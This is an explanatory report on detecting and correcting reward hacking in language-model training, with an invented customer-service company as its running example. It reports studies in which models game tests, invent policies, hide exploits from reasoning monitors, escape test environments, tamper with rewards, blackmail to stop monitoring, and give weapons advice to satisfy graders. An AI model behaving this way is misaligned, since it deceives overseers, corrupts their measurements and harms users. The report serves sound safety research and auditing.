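Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passage. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward can only depend on how plausible the argument sounds.

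They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Without the full passages, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn, but it may not explain all of the original decline. They did not rerun the other reading version or the programming task, where cropping had affected about a third of the problems, or repeat the human study.

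Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training software commonly cuts off long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF, since the experiment is weak evidence that training with adequate information makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues did not dispute that people approved these models' wrong answers more often, and a developer with few labels can easily recreate the experiment's conditions. The invented company does so if its reward model scores refund answers without being given the order or the terms of sale.

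An audit by raters with the same blind spot could then show progress even if the model had not improved. Suppose 60% of the assistant's answers are right both before and after training, and staff approve 95% of the right ones. If the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 30% to 48%, as it did for programs, their overall approval rate rises from 69% to 76%. More such ratings would only make the company more certain of the false gain.

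Staff can measure this error by rechecking some answers more thoroughly. For example, the company could spend 160 of its judgements on ordinary ratings and the other 40 on rechecking a random 40 of those answers, with the order records open and no time limit. Suppose staff first approve 70% of the 160, and the recheck overturns 4 of the 40 verdicts, all of them approvals. Prediction-powered inference, with the quick ratings in place of the AI judge, then gives an estimate of 60%, give or take 11 points. The quick ratings alone would give 70%, give or take 7 points, but that figure is probably too high.

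### Deciding how to count gamed outputs

An audit's result also depends on how the auditors score the gaming they find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

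METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
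| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

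The same choice arises in a small audit. Suppose that of the company's 200 answers, 130 are good, 40 are honest failures and 30 are gamed:

| Treatment of the 30 gamed answers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 130 / 200 = 65% |
| Discard | 130 / 170 = 76% |
| Count as successes | 160 / 200 = 80% |

A company that wants to know how many customers get a good answer should count gamed answers as failures. This may understate how well the assistant would do if the loophole were closed, since it might have answered some of those questions properly. Discarding the gamed answers instead assumes that it would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, which is optimistic if it games mainly the questions it can't answer. The company should choose which rule to use before the audit and report the number of gamed answers separately, so readers can recalculate the result with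 the other rule.

### What published cheating rates can show

Organisations also disagree about what to count as gaming. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action a model takes to achieve a task's goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The second figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 percentage points if the runs were independent. The institute calls its rates lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cheating. The models didn't consistently admit what they had done when asked, so asking them was no substitute for checking.

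Gray Swan, an AI security company, published reward-hacking rates for newer models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the same figures, each an average over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
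| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, a rate of 0.8% is a fifth of one scenario, so the figures must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model hacks it, but gives little information about other scenarios. If a model always hacks some scenarios and never hacks the rest, a rate near 50% measured on 25 scenarios has a margin of error of about 20 points, however many times each scenario is run.

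The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to be an accident of which scenarios Gray Swan chose. But the 12-point gap between Grok and Gemini and the 3-point gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's could be, because each scenario that a model hacks every time adds 4 points to its rate.

These rates don't measure how often a model hacks in everyday use, which would require scenarios drawn at random from everyday tasks. Even if the 25 scenarios were drawn that way, a model that hacked none of them could still hack up to 11% of everyday tasks, by the same calculation that gives 1.5% for 200 clean answers.

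## Responding when a model has learned to game its reward

Suppose staff at the invented company audit 200 answers and judge that 30 of them game the reward. In 22 of the 30, the assistant cites a company policy that doesn't exist, because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite a rule. The company should stop training and hold back the release. It then has to find out when the behaviour began, decide whether to return to an earlier version, correct the reward, retrain, and audit the result with new judgements.

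### Finding when the gaming began

Further training on the same reward would make invented policies more common and leave fewer honest answers for a corrected reward to reinforce. The company should keep every saved version of the assistant, because it needs them to work out when the exploit began.

Once staff know that the model invents policies, the company can find out when this became common without collecting more ratings. A program can pick out the policies that an answer cites and compare them with the terms of sale. Each version of the model it checks answers the same 2,000 questions. If the share of invented policies only rises during training, the company can check the middle version first and keep halving the range. About six checks are enough to find the first of 50 versions with a share above 1%.

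Gaming usually begins well before anyone notices it. Suppose 0.1% of answers cite an invented policy at the start of training, and each step multiplies the odds by 1.1. The share reaches 1% after 24 steps and 11%, the rate in the audit, after about 50. Restoring the checkpoint from ten steps earlier would still leave the exploit in 4% of answers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Developers resumed training from a version that had not learned these habits, and changed the training environments (the tasks and their automatic scoring) so that the model would not learn them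 again.

### Going back or continuing

Continuing to train the current model saves computing time and keeps anything useful it has learned, but a corrected reward may not remove the model's habit of gaming.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tested this on 256 programming tasks whose tests had loopholes. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 8,000 honest and 3,000 hacking examples, so it knew some exploits from the start. They counted an output as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden correctness check. In their own method, a hack keeps its reward, but a larger model rewrites the tests so the exploit fails from then on.

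| Response to hacking | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks with open loopholes | New tasks solved honestly at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, AI monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, AI monitor reads code only | 0.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, program checks what the code does | 0.1% | 0% | 38.3% |
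| Drop every flagged task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Leave flagged outputs out of the update | 0.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair tests from the start | 0.1% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Repair tests after hacking has taken hold | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

The last row supports going back. That run started from a model that hacked 88.3% of the time on the training tasks. The rate fell to zero within two steps, which is too fast for the policy to have changed much. The repaired tests probably stopped the attempted hacks from passing, so they no longer counted toward the rate. On new tasks with open loopholes, the model still hacked 85.7% of the time after 80 steps of training.

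One possible reason is that failed hacks produce no update when all 16 attempts at a task get zero. If only 1% of attempts were honest solutions, about 15% of these groups of 16 would contain at least one.

Lu and colleagues also tested delaying each repair in runs that started from the original model. A delay of 20 steps made little difference, and the model solved 45.0% of new tasks. A delay of 50 steps reduced this to 39.2%, but the model still hacked on only 0.2% of attempts at new tasks, because the repairs were made before hacking rose sharply. A developer who catches gaming this early can reasonably correct the reward and continue training. However, most conditions had only one run, and the researchers did not compare late repair with going back to an earlier version of the model and repairing from there.

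Training on good examples afterwards can also hide bad behavior instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes these models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could pass the standard test questions and still give harmful answers when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as code. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of the same questions with the code format.

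The invented company has found the exploit in 11% of its current model's answers, but in less than 1% of answers from an earlier saved version, so it should go back to that version. It may lose little by doing so, because overoptimisation may already have been making the later versions worse.

When a model has learned to game its reward, developers should keep that version for testing, because its answers show where the reward is wrong. Preference-based reward repair compares a policy's outputs with those of a reference policy for the same reason.

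### Correcting more than one exploit

If the company only removes the reward for invented policies, the other 8 gamed answers, 4% of the total, will remain. Those exploits may spread once the model is no longer rewarded for inventing policies, as Lyu and colleagues found when they blocked the first exploit to take hold.

Lu and colleagues repaired the tests before training to close the loopholes they could find with the starting model. This fixed 9 of the 256 tasks, and the model then hacked about as often as it did with no repairs (37.2% of outputs, compared with 36.9%). When they copied each fix to every task with the same kind of loophole, they fixed 192 tasks and the rate fell to 0.05%. The 64 unfixed tasks accounted for 14 of the 19 remaining hacks during training.

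The company should therefore look for the fault that allowed the exploit. If the reward model never receives the terms of sale, it can't detect invented policies, discounts or guarantees. Giving it the terms could fix all three problems, while a rule against invented policies fixes only the first.

A policy can game even secure tests if they cover too few cases. In a separate experiment with 32 tasks, the tests were secure but covered only two or three cases each. In one task, both public examples had the answer 1, and the policy learned to return 1 for every number of the same form, which is wrong for 15. Lu and colleagues used a program to compare the policy's passing solutions on new inputs, then added tests for the inputs where the solutions disagreed. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

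A correction can also make the reward worse. Lu and colleagues accepted a repair only if the task and its scored tests were unchanged, the exploit now failed, and known good solutions still passed. In two runs, their detector wrongly flagged valid solutions 448 times, and these conditions blocked every resulting repair. The method relies on all correct programs getting the same result on a given test. Good answers aren't guaranteed to behave this way under a reward model, because a correction that lowers the scores of answers citing invented policies may also lower the scores of some that cite real ones. The company should test the new reward on the 22 bad answers and on many good answers that cite real policies.

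### Training against a detector

Subtracting points whenever a detector flags an answer, without diagnosing the problem first, trains the model to produce more of the gamed answers that the detector misses, because those answers keep their full reward.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 gamed answers are obvious and 100 look innocent. The detector catches 95% of the obvious ones and 5% of the others, or 86% overall. That leaves 45 obvious and 95 innocent-looking answers with their reward. If the policy's gamed answers then came to match that mixture, which could happen without the policy planning it, the same detector would catch only 34% of them. Flags would become rarer even if the policy gamed its reward as often as before, and the developer could mistake the drop for success.

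In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, an AI monitor that read the model's written reasoning and code caught fewer than 1% of hacks after step 67. The model increasingly described its exploits as routine engineering, and the share of passing outputs whose code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%.

The other two penalties in the table did prevent hacking, so training against a detector doesn't always fail. A policy can change how it describes an exploit without breaking the exploit, but it is harder to change what the code does. However, one of the successful penalties, which used a monitor that read only code, wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions and penalised about 86 of them for every real hack it caught.

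Dropping flagged tasks was even worse. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of valid solutions, a task with 16 valid attempts has a 28% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms and real hacks together removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six toy environments in which penalties failed to suppress the undetectable form of a hack. The researchers tuned the environments to produce this failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how often. Because of this risk, Anthropic avoids training on its models' written reasoning, though it found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident. The company also modified a new classifier for its training environments so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

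### How far learned gaming spreads

A model that learns one exploit may use similar ones elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tested their models on two kinds of loophole that had not appeared in training. On 52% of attempts, the model trained without any countermeasure used answers left in old files, which was similar to what it had done during training. It never used answers stored in encoded settings.

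Learning to hack a reward can also lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, found this in models that learned to hack Anthropic's coding environments. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the researchers combined reinforcement learning with training on synthetic documents, which are texts generated for the purpose. The models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Preventing the hacking, varied safety training and a change to the training prompt each reduced the misalignment.

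*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The models were trained on programming problems, 103 in all, with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt hinted at the available exploits. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. They also became more willing to deceive users, to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and to frame a colleague. Models trained on a repaired version of the problems did not show this increase.

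Other replications found less misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, found low rates on every test except the one about framing a colleague. The study that used only reinforcement learning found hacking without egregious misalignment, as its title indicates.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found hackable. Anthropic reports that the model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

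A secondary account adds that the model was no worse than an ordinary Claude model on tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user plan an attack, but a prompt that announced grading and made the grader visible could induce it to do such things. Anthropic's summary is consistent with this account, since the weapons advice was for a grader, but the summary doesn't report the results on ungraded tasks.

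The two Anthropic experiments therefore had different results on how far gaming spreads, and several differences between them could explain this. They used different models and environments, and the earlier one added synthetic documents, which Anthropic's summary of the later one doesn't mention. The documents can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny found broad misalignment without them. They suspect that models learn to associate reward hacking with bad character from their original training text, and the strength of that association may vary between models.

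Even the narrower result is not very reassuring, because a model may treat many situations as graded, possibly including a customer chat that ends with a request for a rating.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

The change to the training prompt, called *inoculation prompting*, is to present the exploit as acceptable. One version that MacDiarmid and colleagues used included the words "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this helps developers understand their environments. The model still learns to hack, but the hacking no longer conflicts with its instructions, so it is less likely to generalise to other bad behaviour.

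In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such prompts hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, though one of them agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

The prompt has to be present during training. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model's outputs then favored reward hacking, even under challenge. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents. A model's outputs about reward hacking are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from hacking.

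Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave hidden misalignment too. The inoculation prompt brought it back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form. Training the model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. All their experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

Inoculation would not solve the invented company's problem, because the gamed answers themselves harm its customers and the method lets the model keep learning to produce them. Inoculation instructions also did not reliably prevent hacking in the earlier comparison of coding interventions. The company could still use such an instruction as a precaution against wider effects while it corrects the reward.

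### Retraining and auditing with few labels

These experiments used coding or agent tasks with known flaws, where researchers could usually check whether an output was a hack. The hacking rates they found don't carry over to an assistant that pads its answers or invents policies, and none of them tested whether such habits lead to broader misbehaviour. The finding about late repair is more likely to carry over. A corrected reward acts only on the situations that training covers, so good behaviour in those situations is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

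Anthropic's experience also suggests caution about audits. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of the environments and restored those only after fixing them. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings as false alarms. Claude models still gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment of these incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that has no permitted solution.

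The company needs 200 new judgements, because it used the old audit answers to design the correction. It could divide them as follows:

| Judgements | Answers to rate |
|---|---|
| 120 | Random new questions |
| 40 | Questions that the terms of sale don't settle, where the honest answer is that the assistant doesn't know |
| 40 | Twenty questions, each asked with and without a line saying that the answer will be scored |

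Only the first group gives an estimate of the overall rate, and 120 clean answers would put the upper bound on that rate at about 2.5%. The second group tests whether the assistant still invents something when no honest answer is likely to score well. The third group is too small to measure a modest effect, but if announcing a score made the assistant game 30% of its answers, a sample of twenty would almost certainly include at least one gamed answer.

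The program that checks policies can run on all 20,000 new questions without using any human judgements. If it finds almost no invented policies but staff find a different exploit, the company has to repeat the same steps. After a second failure on the same kind of question, the company would do better to take those questions out of training and have staff answer them.
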